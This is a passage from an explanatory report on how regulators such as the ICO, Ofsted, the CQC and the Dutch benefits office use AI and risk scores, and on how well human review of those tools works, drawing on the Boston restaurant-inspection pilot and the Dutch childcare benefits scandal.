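# Human review of AI-assisted regulatory inspections, complaints and enquiries

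## What inspectors and contact staff decide, and where AI enters

A regulator is a public body that checks whether organisations follow the law in some field, such as food safety, schooling or the handling of personal data. It gets its information mainly by sending inspectors and hearing from the public. Some people write with a complaint about an organisation they think has wronged them or somebody else. Others write with an enquiry about the rules or what has happened to their case. Contact staff read, sort and answer these messages.

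Regulators have begun to hand parts of both jobs to artificial intelligence (AI), and they usually add that a person stays in charge. The UK government, for example, published records on its own algorithmic tools, including one that sorts the Treasury's correspondence and one for written enquiries to the Foreign Office's consular service. It said that in every case "trained staff remain behind the ultimate decision-making process". This could describe an official who reads every letter or one who sees a letter only when the sender objects to the answer. To know which a regulator means, one has to look at the job step by step.

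### An inspection, from selection to appeal

A restaurant inspection in England starts when someone at the local council picks the restaurant from the premises due a visit. An officer visits, looks at the kitchen and the paperwork, talks to the staff and scores what they find. Councils follow a common manual, the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2023), which has a fixed table for turning the scores into a rating from 0 to 5, so the officer uses judgement in scoring, not in setting the rating. The council notifies the owner and publishes the rating online. If the officer has found something dangerous, the council can also take enforcement action, up to closing the kitchen. The owner can appeal, publish a reply alongside the rating, or fix the problems and ask for another visit.

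AI can now be used at nearly all of these steps, beginning with selection. The Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* describes a model that predicted which food businesses were more likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils could visit those first. A person would have checked each predicted rating before anyone acted on it, but the agency never put the model into live use. Selection can also determine how thorough an inspection is. Ofsted (2024), the schools inspectorate for England, was using AI in its risk assessment of schools it had rated good, to help decide whether the next inspection would be graded or ungraded.

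Inspectors' findings then shape the next round of selection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) began a pilot of one-day visits in April 2026 and completed about 46 that month. It chooses facilities by product type, past results and how they operate, and it plans to use the findings to improve the risk models that direct later visits. Facilities that inspectors don't visit add no findings to those models, so mistakes in selection can persist.

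Inspections still mostly need a person on the premises, but the evidence they produce is largely text. In the United States, the inspector general for veterans' health care uses Copilot Chat, a general-purpose AI assistant, to review interview transcripts, questionnaire answers and physical observations, as Graham reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (2026). Ofsted is piloting a *Survey Summarisation Tool* that condenses the comments parents and learners send in around an inspection.

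Software can carry out the inspection itself when the premises are a website. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has built AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to go through an online purchase as a customer would and record what they find, such as compulsory fees that appear only at the checkout. The agents have helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others, according to the DRCF (2026), a forum of four UK regulators. In December 2025, the FDA gave its staff AI agents for work that includes inspections and compliance, as Mendez reported in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (2025).

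The inspector then writes the report. Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, in testing in November 2025, suggests wording for parts of a report on a children's home, but only after the inspector has entered a judgement. The inspector or the regulator still decides the rating and any enforcement. On appeal, a new person reviews the case, often relying almost entirely on the file. If an AI has summarised the evidence and drafted the report, that file includes text the AI wrote.

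### A complaint, from receipt to review

Suppose a woman emails the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, because her former employer will not show her the data it holds on her. Before anyone can work on her complaint, it has to be entered as a case in the ICO's computer system, with her name, the employer's name and what the complaint is about in the correct fields. A tool now does most of this work. When staff did it by hand, it took 12 to 15 minutes a case on average and occupied the equivalent of nine and a half full-time people, according to the ICO's public record of the tool, *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*.

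An AI system now reads the email and extracts the details. A separate routine compares the employer's name with those in the ICO's database, allowing for small differences in spelling. If the details pass a set of validation rules, the software creates the case and sends it to a queue for a case officer. Otherwise, a person creates the case as before. The ICO opened about 6,340 cases a month in the year before it wrote the record, and it expected the software to handle more than 90% of them. An officer has to check every case the software creates, which comes with the original email attached.

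The next stage is triage, when somebody decides how urgent the complaint is, what it is about and which team should have it. The ICO does not let its tool set priorities, but other offices use AI to do this. The office then replies, and AI can draft or send the reply. For enquiries and many complaints, the reply ends the matter, and a person who receives a wrong answer may act on it. If the complaint goes further, an officer investigates and asks the employer for its side. The officer weighs the two accounts, perhaps with an AI summary of a long correspondence, and decides the outcome. A complainant who disagrees can usually ask for a review, first inside the organisation and in some cases from an ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about public services.

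A restaurant owner who gets a rating of 1 knows that the council has made a decision, and the council explains how to challenge it. The woman who complained gets no such notice if her email is placed at the bottom of a queue, so she knows only that nobody has replied.

### Two kinds of AI and their errors

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), a complaints body, has plans for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) uses the term "AI" to cover planning, classification, prediction and content generation. The difference between these tasks matters a good deal to anyone who has to check the output.

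A predictive model assigns a score or category to each new case. Its developers use software to find the features that went with bad outcomes in past cases with known results, such as old inspections. Somebody then has to choose a threshold above which the regulator will act. The model's typical error is to put a case on the wrong side of that threshold.

Suppose a council has 1,000 premises to inspect, of which 50 are dangerous. The model marks 100 as high risk and is right about 35 of them. Officers who visit those 100 will notice the 65 false alarms. The other 15 dangerous premises are missed cases, meaning serious cases that the model has marked as low priority. They are among the 900 premises that nobody is visiting, so even a careful human check of the high-risk list will not find them.

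Errors of this sort may also affect some groups more than others, because the model learns from whatever past records contain. The Food Standards Agency gave "multiple reasons and competing priorities" for not using its hygiene model. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) reports a specific concern, that data on demographics and on the type of food an outlet served could bias the model against certain businesses.

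Large language models, which developers train on a very large body of writing, can draft, summarise and classify text and answer questions. The ICO's email reader and both Ofsted tools are of this kind. The typical error is hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact. Regulators can reduce hallucination by having the system first retrieve relevant passages from approved documents and then answer from those. One DRCF member does this with internal forms and their attachments, but the DRCF counts the method as only one check among several because it does not remove errors entirely.

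Summaries can also leave things out. When Ofsted tested its survey tool, the themes did not always reflect the range of what people had written, and the developers had to revise their instructions to the model. An invented sentence appears in the summary, where a reader can check it against the source. Finding an omitted comment requires going back to the responses, much as finding a missed case requires looking through the low-risk pile.

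The two kinds overlap in practice. Ofsted's tool also uses a language model to classify comments, flagging those that may point to a child at risk, and it can miss a case just as an inspection score can.

### Three forms of human oversight

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must act on each AI output before it takes effect. The ICO officer who checks every new case and the inspector who edits a suggested paragraph are both in the loop. Officials often use the phrase more loosely for any arrangement that involves a person, which makes it hard to tell two quite different jobs apart.

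One role for a person is to watch a system and step in when something looks wrong. The system's outputs take effect automatically, and the supervisor sees totals, alerts or a sample. The ICO's arrangement would become this kind of supervision if officers stopped checking each case and a manager looked at a weekly error count instead. The supervisor can spot a fault that affects hundreds of cases, perhaps sooner than officers who see one case each, but would almost certainly miss a single complaint filed under the wrong employer.

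The other approach is to review on appeal, where no person looks at a case until somebody objects. The reviewer therefore sees only the errors that somebody noticed, minded and had the energy to contest. The owner of a restaurant with an unfairly low rating may well appeal, but an owner whose dirty kitchen got the top rating of 5 will not, and the customers do not know the rating is wrong. Appeal works least well for triage, because people cannot easily contest a ranking they have never seen.

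*Decision making machines?*, by the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026), divides automated decision-making by what the machine does, into decision support, triage and full automation. These categories do not correspond one to one with the three kinds of oversight. With a triage tool, a person may confirm every label, a supervisor may monitor the labels on a dashboard, or nobody may check them until someone complains about how their complaint was handled.

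Even a person who must approve every output may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Ofsted lists a version of this among the risks of its survey tool. The summary could miss an important comment, and the inspector could then give the matter less weight because they rely on the AI to identify what is important. During the pilot, lead inspectors therefore do not see the tool's output and still read every response themselves.

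### What follows from an output

How much an AI tool's output matters depends on what staff do with it. Two complaints offices might use the same software to label each message "urgent" or "routine". In the first, staff read every message by the end of the day, starting with the urgent ones, so a wrong label delays the sender by a few hours. In the second, staff read only the urgent messages, and everyone else gets a standard letter that closes the case. The label then determines which cases are closed unread, regardless of who is meant to decide under the office's policy. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) lists triage among the lower-risk uses of AI, which is accurate for the first office but not the second.

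Judging a regulator's promise of human review therefore requires knowing what the person decides in each case, what they can see and how much time they have, as well as having a description of the software.

The first two questions have fairly good answers for the ICO's tool. The officer decides whether the details are right and whether the case is linked to the right people. This is a real decision, because linking a case to the wrong contact could send a letter about someone's private affairs to a stranger. The officer can also see the original email, so the check does not depend on the tool's version of it.

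Checking automated cases can use up much of the time that automation saves. The old manual process would have taken between 1,140 and 1,425 hours to handle the 5,700 cases now automated each month. If an officer spends three minutes checking each case, the checks take 285 hours and the ICO saves most of that time. At ten minutes each, they take 950 hours and most of the saving is lost. A manager who promises a certain saving therefore also roughly sets how long an officer can spend on each case.

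## Choosing whom to inspect: risk scores and inspectors' judgement

Few regulators have enough staff to visit everyone they regulate as often as they would like. In 2016, health inspectors in one large US city had to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*). Inspectors have traditionally chosen whom to visit using memory, complaints and the date of the last visit. Inspection targeting adds a risk score, a number meant to show how likely each place is to be breaking the rules.

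A risk score influences which kitchens inspectors visit. A regulator can still easily promise that a person stays in charge of the process, because the score does not close kitchens and an inspector decides what is wrong during the visit. But an inspector can correct the score only by knowing something it leaves out or by noticing where it goes wrong.

### How past inspections become a risk score

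Model builders first choose what the model should predict. The US city gave each violation one point for a minor defect such as standing water, two for a critical violation more likely to contaminate food, and five for a risk factor for food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. The model's target was the total. Choosing that target involved a judgement about public health, since it counts five instances of standing water as equal to one of poor refrigeration.

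Next, the developers collect past inspections and match each result with what the office could have known beforehand. The city's more elaborate model used over 30,000 inspections from about nine years, along with customer reviews from Yelp. Its inputs included earlier violations, the time since the last visit, how many businesses were nearby, how many inspections those businesses had had, and words such as "unclean" in reviews. Software then searched for combinations of these inputs that went with high totals, using a random forest, which builds many decision trees (each a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs) and averages their predictions.

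The developers test the model on inspections that were not used to train it, preferably later ones. If it predicts well enough, they score and rank every current restaurant. The cut-off usually depends on how many visits the office can make, so "high risk" may only mean that a restaurant ranked high enough to be visited that month.

All of this depends on inspection results, and places that nobody has inspected have none. Suppose a council has 200 takeaways and 200 bakeries. Its officers have always worried more about takeaways, so they have visited 150 of them and found serious problems at 30, or 20%. They have visited only ten bakeries and found a problem at one. A model will score bakeries at about half the risk of takeaways, but with ten visits, the true rate for bakeries could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the council then sends its officers only to takeaways for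 another year, it will learn nothing new about bakeries.

The results also depend on who did the inspecting. If one officer is stricter than the rest, the restaurants in that officer's area will have worse records and higher risk scores, even if their kitchens are no dirtier. Data from outside the office, such as consumer data, can avoid this problem, but customers' prejudices may then influence where the government sends its inspectors. Ho and Altenburger (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, showed that using consumer data to target food-safety inspections can disproportionately harm Asian establishments.

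### The Boston pilot

The best-known test in this field of whether inspectors make good use of a score took place in that US city. The 2022 paper does not name the city, but an earlier version, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, identified it as Boston. The final version is Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*.

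The pilot ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016 and compared three ways of choosing restaurants. The first was the inspectors' judgement. The head inspector asked each of them to rank the restaurants in their area in the order they intended to visit them. The second was what the researchers called a "data-poor" algorithm, which ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections and was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The third was the "data-rich" algorithm, the random forest that used Yelp data. It was one of the winners of an open contest that more than 700 people had signed up for.

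For each period of about two weeks, the city took the top restaurants from all three rankings, removed duplicates, shuffled them and gave each inspector a single list to work down in order. It told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants that seemed more likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them, so a dislike of algorithms is less likely to explain what followed.

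The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, and inspectors visited 361 of them. The main analysis covers the 280 visited restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Data-poor algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Data-rich algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
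| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The restaurants that each algorithm picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose. The difference was five points, equivalent to one more violation of the most serious kind at each restaurant. The random forest did hardly any better than the simple average, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points in either direction.

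Inspectors nonetheless visited the restaurants chosen by the algorithms only about half as often as those they had chosen themselves. Nearly all the inspectors did this, so the gap was not due to a few individuals. The restaurants that more than one method had ranked highly were the worst, and inspectors visited fewer than a third of them.

On these averages, moving 50 visits from the inspectors' choices to the algorithms' would have uncovered roughly 250 more points of violations if the unvisited restaurants were as bad as the visited ones, but nobody knows whether they were. The researchers looked for signs that inspectors had picked the most promising restaurants from the algorithms' lists and found none. The restaurants they visited ranked no higher in the algorithms' rankings than the inspectors' own picks did in the inspectors' rankings. The true gain could still be smaller, because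 the skipped restaurants may have been cleaner for reasons the ranking did not capture.

The inspectors' own ranking also may not have fully reflected which restaurants they thought were riskiest. The city had asked for the order in which they intended to visit, and assumed that they put the riskiest restaurants first. They had been trained to do this and had some reason to, since a dirty restaurant they left alone could later produce a complaint and more work.

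When city staff later asked why they had departed from the list, the inspectors most often said that it did not account for distance. The travel data do not support this very well, since an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also checked other possible aims. The restaurants inspectors chose had gone slightly longer since their last visit, at 181 days against 165 and 153 for the two algorithms, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Inspectors did not find more of the most serious violations, and the restaurants they chose were no more popular.

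A likelier explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older and cheaper businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly were on average 7.3 years old, compared with 3.2 years for those that only the data-poor algorithm ranked highly and 1.7 years for those that only the data-rich algorithm ranked highly. Selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive.

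Better predictions therefore did not lead to better decisions. Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to its old system of setting priorities by required visits and complaints. The published paper is slightly less critical of the inspectors than the draft. Kim and colleagues concluded that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but without substantially improving the overall results.

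### Discretion as a safeguard

Regulators often present an inspector's freedom to ignore a risk score as protection against a bad model. In the Boston pilot, both models were fairly good, and inspectors' overrides cancelled most of their benefit. Overrides could still help when a model fails, which the pilot did not test. But they protect against a bad model only if inspectors reject the score more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The Boston inspectors seem to have rejected good and bad suggestions at much the same rate. If so, they would have ignored about 70% of a broken model's suggestions and followed the rest.

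Inspectors may be pursuing aims that the score omits, as managers in other cities argued when the researchers interviewed them. One said restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits as the season approaches, because they get busy and fall behind on hygiene. Another said it made no sense to drive to high-violating restaurants all over the county when an inspector could visit several in one area. All the departments interviewed, 29 for the draft and 55 for the published paper, left inspectors considerable freedom to set priorities.

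Some of these aims are real, but the pilot could not measure them. Inspections deter violations as well as detect them. If owners with clean records learn that they won't be inspected, they may clean less carefully, and a model trained on data from their cleaner years will be slow to detect the change. A department may also want to treat neighbourhoods fairly, even if this finds fewer violations per visit.

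However, the argument covers two kinds of knowledge. Travel time and fairness between neighbourhoods apply to every inspector every week. A department that cares about them can write them into the rule, for example by grouping each list by area, and then check whether the rule works. The baseball season is the sort of local knowledge that an inspector may have but that may be missing from the data. If both kinds are left to each inspector's discretion, the department cannot tell a good reason for skipping a restaurant from a habit.

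Research in other fields shows mixed results when people override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied judges who used a risk score when deciding on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in social policy, found that human oversight of an algorithm can improve both efficiency and equity, and points out that people may have information the algorithm lacks and can weigh aims other than accuracy. Human review can therefore work, but a regulator has no grounds for assuming that its own reviewers improve on the score until it has compared the results.

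Green (2022) goes further and argues that policies of human oversight create "a false sense of security", allowing agencies to adopt harmful algorithms and avoid blame for them. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm. Boston's experience supports at least this requirement, because without the pilot the city could have described its inspectors' discretion as a safeguard and nobody would have had evidence to contradict it.

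### Intelligent Monitoring and hospital ratings

Sometimes the problem is the score itself. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013 to predict which National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts were most likely to provide poor care. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. After visiting every trust at least once, the CQC planned to use such scores to decide which ones to inspect.

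The CQC and the consultants McKinsey chose about 150 indicators for Intelligent Monitoring, such as death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. The tool was not trained on past inspections. Each trust scored 0 on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. The tool added up the scores and divided the sum by the highest possible total. A trust with 100 relevant indicators, of which four showed risk and two showed elevated risk, would score 8 out of 200, or 4%. This would put it in band 4 of six, where band 1 is the most worrying.

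*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared trusts' risk scores with the ratings inspectors later gave them. It covered all 103 inspections that the CQC had completed and published under its new system by September 2015, and matched each rating with the trust's most recent score before the visit. The study classed bands 1 to 3 as high risk, and ratings of "requires improvement" or "inadequate" as poor performance. Inspectors gave one of these two ratings to 39 of the 50 high-risk trusts (78%) and 43 of the 53 low-risk trusts (81%), so the low-risk group performed slightly worse.

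The tool classified 49 of the 103 cases correctly, or about 48%. Predicting that every trust was performing poorly would have been correct in 82.

It did slightly better at finding the very worst care. Inspectors rated six of the 27 trusts in band 1 "inadequate", compared with seven of the other 76. This is weak statistical evidence of a real link between band 1 and the worst care. But a regulator that inspected only band 1 would have missed more than half of the 13 trusts rated "inadequate".

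Griffiths and colleagues could not determine why the scores failed. Giving 150 indicators equal weight may have diluted the informative ones, and a problem on one ward may not show up in figures for a whole trust. Inspectors' ratings could be unreliable, or the ratings and the data may have reflected different things. The CQC might also have used other information to bring forward visits to some low-scoring trusts it was worried about, which would make the tool look worse than it was.

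The researchers could discover this only because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust regardless of its score. If it had inspected only the high-risk group, it would have found poor care at 78% of those trusts and might reasonably have concluded that its targeting worked well. It would have missed the 43 poorly performing trusts in the low-risk group. Because poor ratings were so common, the researchers suggested that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random.

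The CQC replaced the tool. According to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, the CQC told a parliamentary committee that it had based the new model on an analysis of which indicators and combinations of indicators were most strongly related to ratings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In both cases, a selection error mainly meant a wasted or missed visit, but in the Netherlands selection itself could do harm. The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes officials should check by hand, for both childcare benefit and help with rent.

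The Dutch finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën (2021), explained the model in a letter to parliament. Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each draft award a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. The office sent officials as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had time to check. When staff were short, they checked only the most extreme scores.

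The office trained the model on applications that officials had earlier judged correct or incorrect. It later added the results of checks that the model had triggered, and some applications chosen at random. The inputs for childcare included income, debts to the benefits office, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner and how far the family lived from the childcare provider. Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score.

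Staff had included nationality because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians at the time, and because in their experience applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The input counted for less as the model received more examples of correct applications from these applicants. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. So it took more than five years for the data to correct the staff's assumption. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

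An official, not the model, decided whether a family should lose its benefit, by checking the application against the law. The official did not know the score or why the file had arrived. If something looked wrong, they asked the family for documents. The office could wrongly cut the benefit if the family did not send them or if the office failed to record them properly. The law was also so strict that a missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Amnesty also points to a bad incentive, since the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

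Some of the harm began before an official opened the file. New applicants whom the model selected had to wait for their first payment, sometimes for months. Existing claimants kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had requested. The EU's highest court later ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

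*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's later study of samples of its own files, reports that the model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, but the study found no sign that they had been harsher with these families than in other checks. They had telephoned the family or a third party, such as the childcare provider, in 140 of 1,200 cases that the model had selected, compared with 83 of 1,200 in the comparison groups. Two professors checked the study's design and results.

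Officials were strict with both groups. Among the childcare cases that the model had selected, 221 families had not fully answered a request for documents, and officials sent reminders to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, they sent reminders to 14 out of 197. Without a reminder, the next step was to cut or stop the benefit. The study did not judge whether individual decisions were right, and the comparison group for rent turned out to be unsuitable, so it does not show that the process as a whole was sound. It does suggest that the damage came largely from harsh rules that officials applied to everyone they checked, while the model determined whom they checked.

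That helps to explain why a person was present throughout and yet could not correct the model. The official's job was to decide whether an application met the legal requirements. If a signature was missing, it did not, regardless of why the file had been selected. Officials saw only the selected families, so they could not compare them with everyone else and find out that a Dutch couple with the same missing signature had never been checked.

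When the office did look at the 1,000 highest scores for childcare, late in 2019, it found a disproportionate number of people without Dutch nationality, without a partner and with a family income below €20,000. The ministry acknowledged that over the years the office had evaluated the model's technical working, the handling of cases and the financial returns, but had not thought enough about the model's purpose and its output as a whole.

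The checks could also have made the model seem more accurate than it was. If some corrections happened because a letter went unanswered or a document got lost, the correction rate of 60% to 70% partly measured how well people coped with official paperwork, not just how many applications were wrong. Those cases then went back into the training data as examples of incorrect applications, so the model would have learned to flag more people like them.

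Showing officials the score would probably not have solved the problem by itself. An official who sees 0.95 on a file may go looking for a fault, which is why Ofsted hides its survey tool's output from lead inspectors during its pilot. A plain reason would have been more useful than a number. Given a reason such as "Selected because the childcare is 40 km from the home", the official knows what to ask and the parent knows what to explain. An official who read "Selected partly because the applicant is not Dutch" in 2013 might have objected. But a single objection changes nothing unless it reaches someone with the authority to change the rule.

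The risk model was one part of a much larger scandal. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the state has recognised as victims.

### Targeting tools in 2026

Governments still use risk scores. Amnesty International (2026) assessed risk profiling systems against human rights standards and cited their use in Denmark for benefit fraud investigations and in France for residence permit applications, as well as in the Netherlands. In the UK, a model scores almost a million requests a year for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says internal government documents show consistent and statistically significant bias in the model, Computer Weekly reported.

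The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has published one of the fuller accounts of a tool currently used by an inspectorate. *Risk Categorisation*, a public record from March 2026, describes a set of rules that produces about 46,000 scores a month and categorises every service as "medium", "high" or "very high" risk. For hospitals' urgent care, family doctors, independent healthcare and adult social care, the category depends partly on a separate risk model, which uses information such as whistleblowing reports, safeguarding alerts and feedback from patients and families. For other services, it depends only on rules about ratings.

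The rules partly address the problem of places that nobody has inspected, by treating missing or old information as a reason to visit. A service is automatically classed as "very high" if it has been registered for two years or more without a rating, or if its rating of "requires improvement" is more than five years old. Where the CQC has no risk model, even a service rated "good" or "outstanding" moves up to "high" after six years. In the bakery example, a rule like this would eventually lead to the bakeries being inspected.

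Inspectors see the category on the service's page, along with the main data behind it, which is more than the Dutch officials had. They can override it using local knowledge. The main risk the CQC lists is that inspectors won't use the scores when deciding what to inspect, and it responds with guidance and regular meetings with staff. It can also track how many people look at the dashboard, but this doesn't show whether the scores affect their decisions. A Boston inspector could have read every list and still chosen restaurants for other reasons. Counting overrides and noting what the inspector found afterwards would be more informative, but the record includes no such figures.

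The CQC usefully compares the scores with inspection outcomes, but the value of the comparison depends on which places are inspected. If inspectors mostly visit services in the top category, the CQC will learn a lot about false alarms and little about missed cases. The weaknesses of Intelligent Monitoring came to light because every hospital was due to be visited, and a tool meant to avoid visiting everybody removes the opportunity to find such weaknesses. The CQC is also developing a machine-learning model to prioritise care home inspections. The model was not yet in use when the CQC published the record. It will depend more heavily on past inspections than fixed rules do.

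Ofsted's 2024 risk assessment of good schools carried a smaller danger of this kind, because it helped decide how thorough the next inspection would be and an inspector visited the school either way. The inspector could notice that something was badly wrong, though less reliably on a lighter visit. Using a score to set the depth of an inspection is therefore safer than using it to decide whether to inspect.

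### What a person has to decide

Reviewing scores one at a time is a poor use of people's time here, because an inspector with a list of 20 restaurants cannot see what the list leaves out. The more important human decision is the choice of selection rule, which comes before any score exists. Someone with authority over inspections needs to decide what counts as a bad outcome, which data the model may use, and how much to weigh travel, deterrence and fairness against finding violations. That person should also compare the places selected with all the places that could have been, both before the model goes live and regularly afterwards. In the Dutch case, this comparison needed only a table of who was on the list, not access to the model's inner workings.

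Agencies should be willing to choose a simpler model. In Boston, the average of past violations did about as well as the random forest, and an official could explain it to a restaurant owner in one sentence. Leaving out Yelp reviews would not have measurably reduced accuracy, and it would have avoided the bias that Ho and Altenburger found in consumer data.

Inspectors should still be able to make exceptions. GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* proposed building "documented exceptions" into data-driven health inspections, which seems right if inspectors record their reasons before the visit. The office can then check a reason such as "new owner, complaints from the neighbours" against what the inspector finds. After a year, it can compare the exceptions with the listed places that inspectors skipped but somebody visited later. If the exceptions turned up more problems, the office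 should add the reasons behind them to the rule, and if they turned up fewer, inspectors should make fewer exceptions. The office should make this comparison for the whole team before judging individuals, because 20 inspections each, the average in the Boston pilot, are far too few to identify the equivalent of the best 10% of judges.

The last decision is how many inspections to choose at random from the premises the model rates as safe. Take again the council with 1,000 premises, 50 of them dangerous, whose model puts 35 of the dangerous ones among the 100 it marks as high risk. If the council moves ten of its 100 visits to random choices among the other 900, it will find about three fewer dangerous premises through targeting, and it will have only about a one in six chance of finding any of the 15 that the model missed. A manager could see this result and cancel the random visits as a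 waste.

The difficulty is the small number of visits. If 30 similar councils pooled their results, they would have 300 random visits a year and could expect to find about five dangerous premises, enough to show that the model was missing some and perhaps what they had in common. If they found none, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of the "safe" premises was dangerous. A much smaller sample is enough where failure is common. Ten random visits to the trusts that Intelligent Monitoring rated low risk would have found about eight performing poorly.

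Random visits work as a check only if inspectors don't know which visits are random, so that every place gets the same scrutiny. The office also has to keep the results of random visits separate from the rest, and someone has to look at them. The Dutch benefits office checked some applications at random, but used them as more training data for the model.

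## Gathering evidence and drafting reports: Ofsted and the Financial Conduct Authority

Ofsted inspects children's homes as well as schools. After visiting a home, an inspector writes a report from notes on what the children and staff said, what the rooms looked like and what was in the home's files. Ofsted can share its reports with the public bodies that arrange children's care, so a social worker deciding where a child should live may rely on the wording as much as on the grade.

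Some of these homes are very small. The one in Ofsted's *Inspection report for children’s home* had room for two children, and only one was living there when the inspector visited. Leaving out a single remark by that child could remove most of the evidence about what living there is like, but including too much detail could identify the child.

### From inspection notes to a first draft

Ofsted's writing assistant produces a first draft of part of such a report. The inspector uploads notes from Microsoft OneNote to a web page, along with a judgement of the home. A script spells out common abbreviations. The text then goes to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which drafts three sections using a separate prompt for each. Further prompts put the result into Ofsted's house style.

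The inspector gets back a Word document with a note at the top explaining what the inspector is responsible for and that the wording is only a suggestion. The inspector edits the draft, writes the other sections and passes the report to colleagues for quality assurance. Ofsted does not name the three sections. Reports on children's homes have three graded headings, which cover children's experiences and progress, how well the home protects them, and its managers, so these are the most likely candidates.

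Even spelling out abbreviations could introduce an error. In an inspector's notes about a child, "CP" can mean child protection or cerebral palsy. If the script picks the wrong one, the model's summary will repeat the error.

### Entering the judgement first

Inspectors have to enter their final judgement before they can generate any text. This order prevents a polished account of a well-run home from swaying an inspector who is still undecided between two grades. Ofsted applied the same principle when it planned on-site tests of its survey tool for summer 2026. A quality assurance inspector would read all the parents' or learners' comments before running the tool on them.

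This order protects the grade but not the text. Suppose an inspector's notes record that a boy likes the staff, that staff physically restrained him twice in one month, and that the manager reviewed only one of the incidents. The inspector rates the home good. The draft reads: "Staff have a warm relationship with the child. They rarely use restraint, and the manager reviews its use." The draft contains no obvious invention, but "rarely" plays down two restraints in a month, and the draft omits that one of them was not reviewed. The grade is still what the inspector entered, but a social worker reading the text would think better of the home than the inspector did.

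Ofsted lists only the inspection evidence as the model's input, although inspectors enter the evidence and their judgement through the same web page. If the model also received a judgement of "good", it would probably pick out the evidence that fits, and the judgement would look better supported than it was. Without the judgement, the model may produce a draft that is more negative than the inspector's view, which would be awkward but useful because the mismatch would give the inspector a reason to go back to the notes.

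Inspectors should be free to change a grade if they later decide it was wrong. Quality assurance can also lead to changes in findings. Ofsted could keep the first judgement, with the time it was entered, and ask for a reason whenever somebody changes it. It would then learn how often grades go up or down after an inspector has read the AI's draft.

Ofsted is not quite consistent about how much influence the draft could have. It says that the tool "has no influence on inspection functions", but the first risk it lists is that AI-generated wording could influence regulatory findings and so breach data protection law on automated decisions. The second statement seems more realistic, since a report's wording is part of its findings.

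### Keeping the requirements out

The assistant does not draft the requirements section, which sets out what the home must do to comply with the regulations. Ofsted says this section needs judgement and decisions that must stay entirely with the inspector. A home that ignores a requirement risks enforcement action, so a mistake here could do more damage than poor wording elsewhere in the report.

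The exclusion could also help reviewers find omissions, because an inspector who writes the requirements straight from the notes produces a separate account of what is wrong with the home. In the example, the inspector might require the manager to review every restraint. A reviewer would find nothing in the AI's text to explain this requirement and would know that something was missing. However, this works only if the failing is serious enough to need a requirement and the inspector works from the notes. If they read the draft first and base the requirements on it, both could fail to mention the missing review.

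### Checking the text against the evidence

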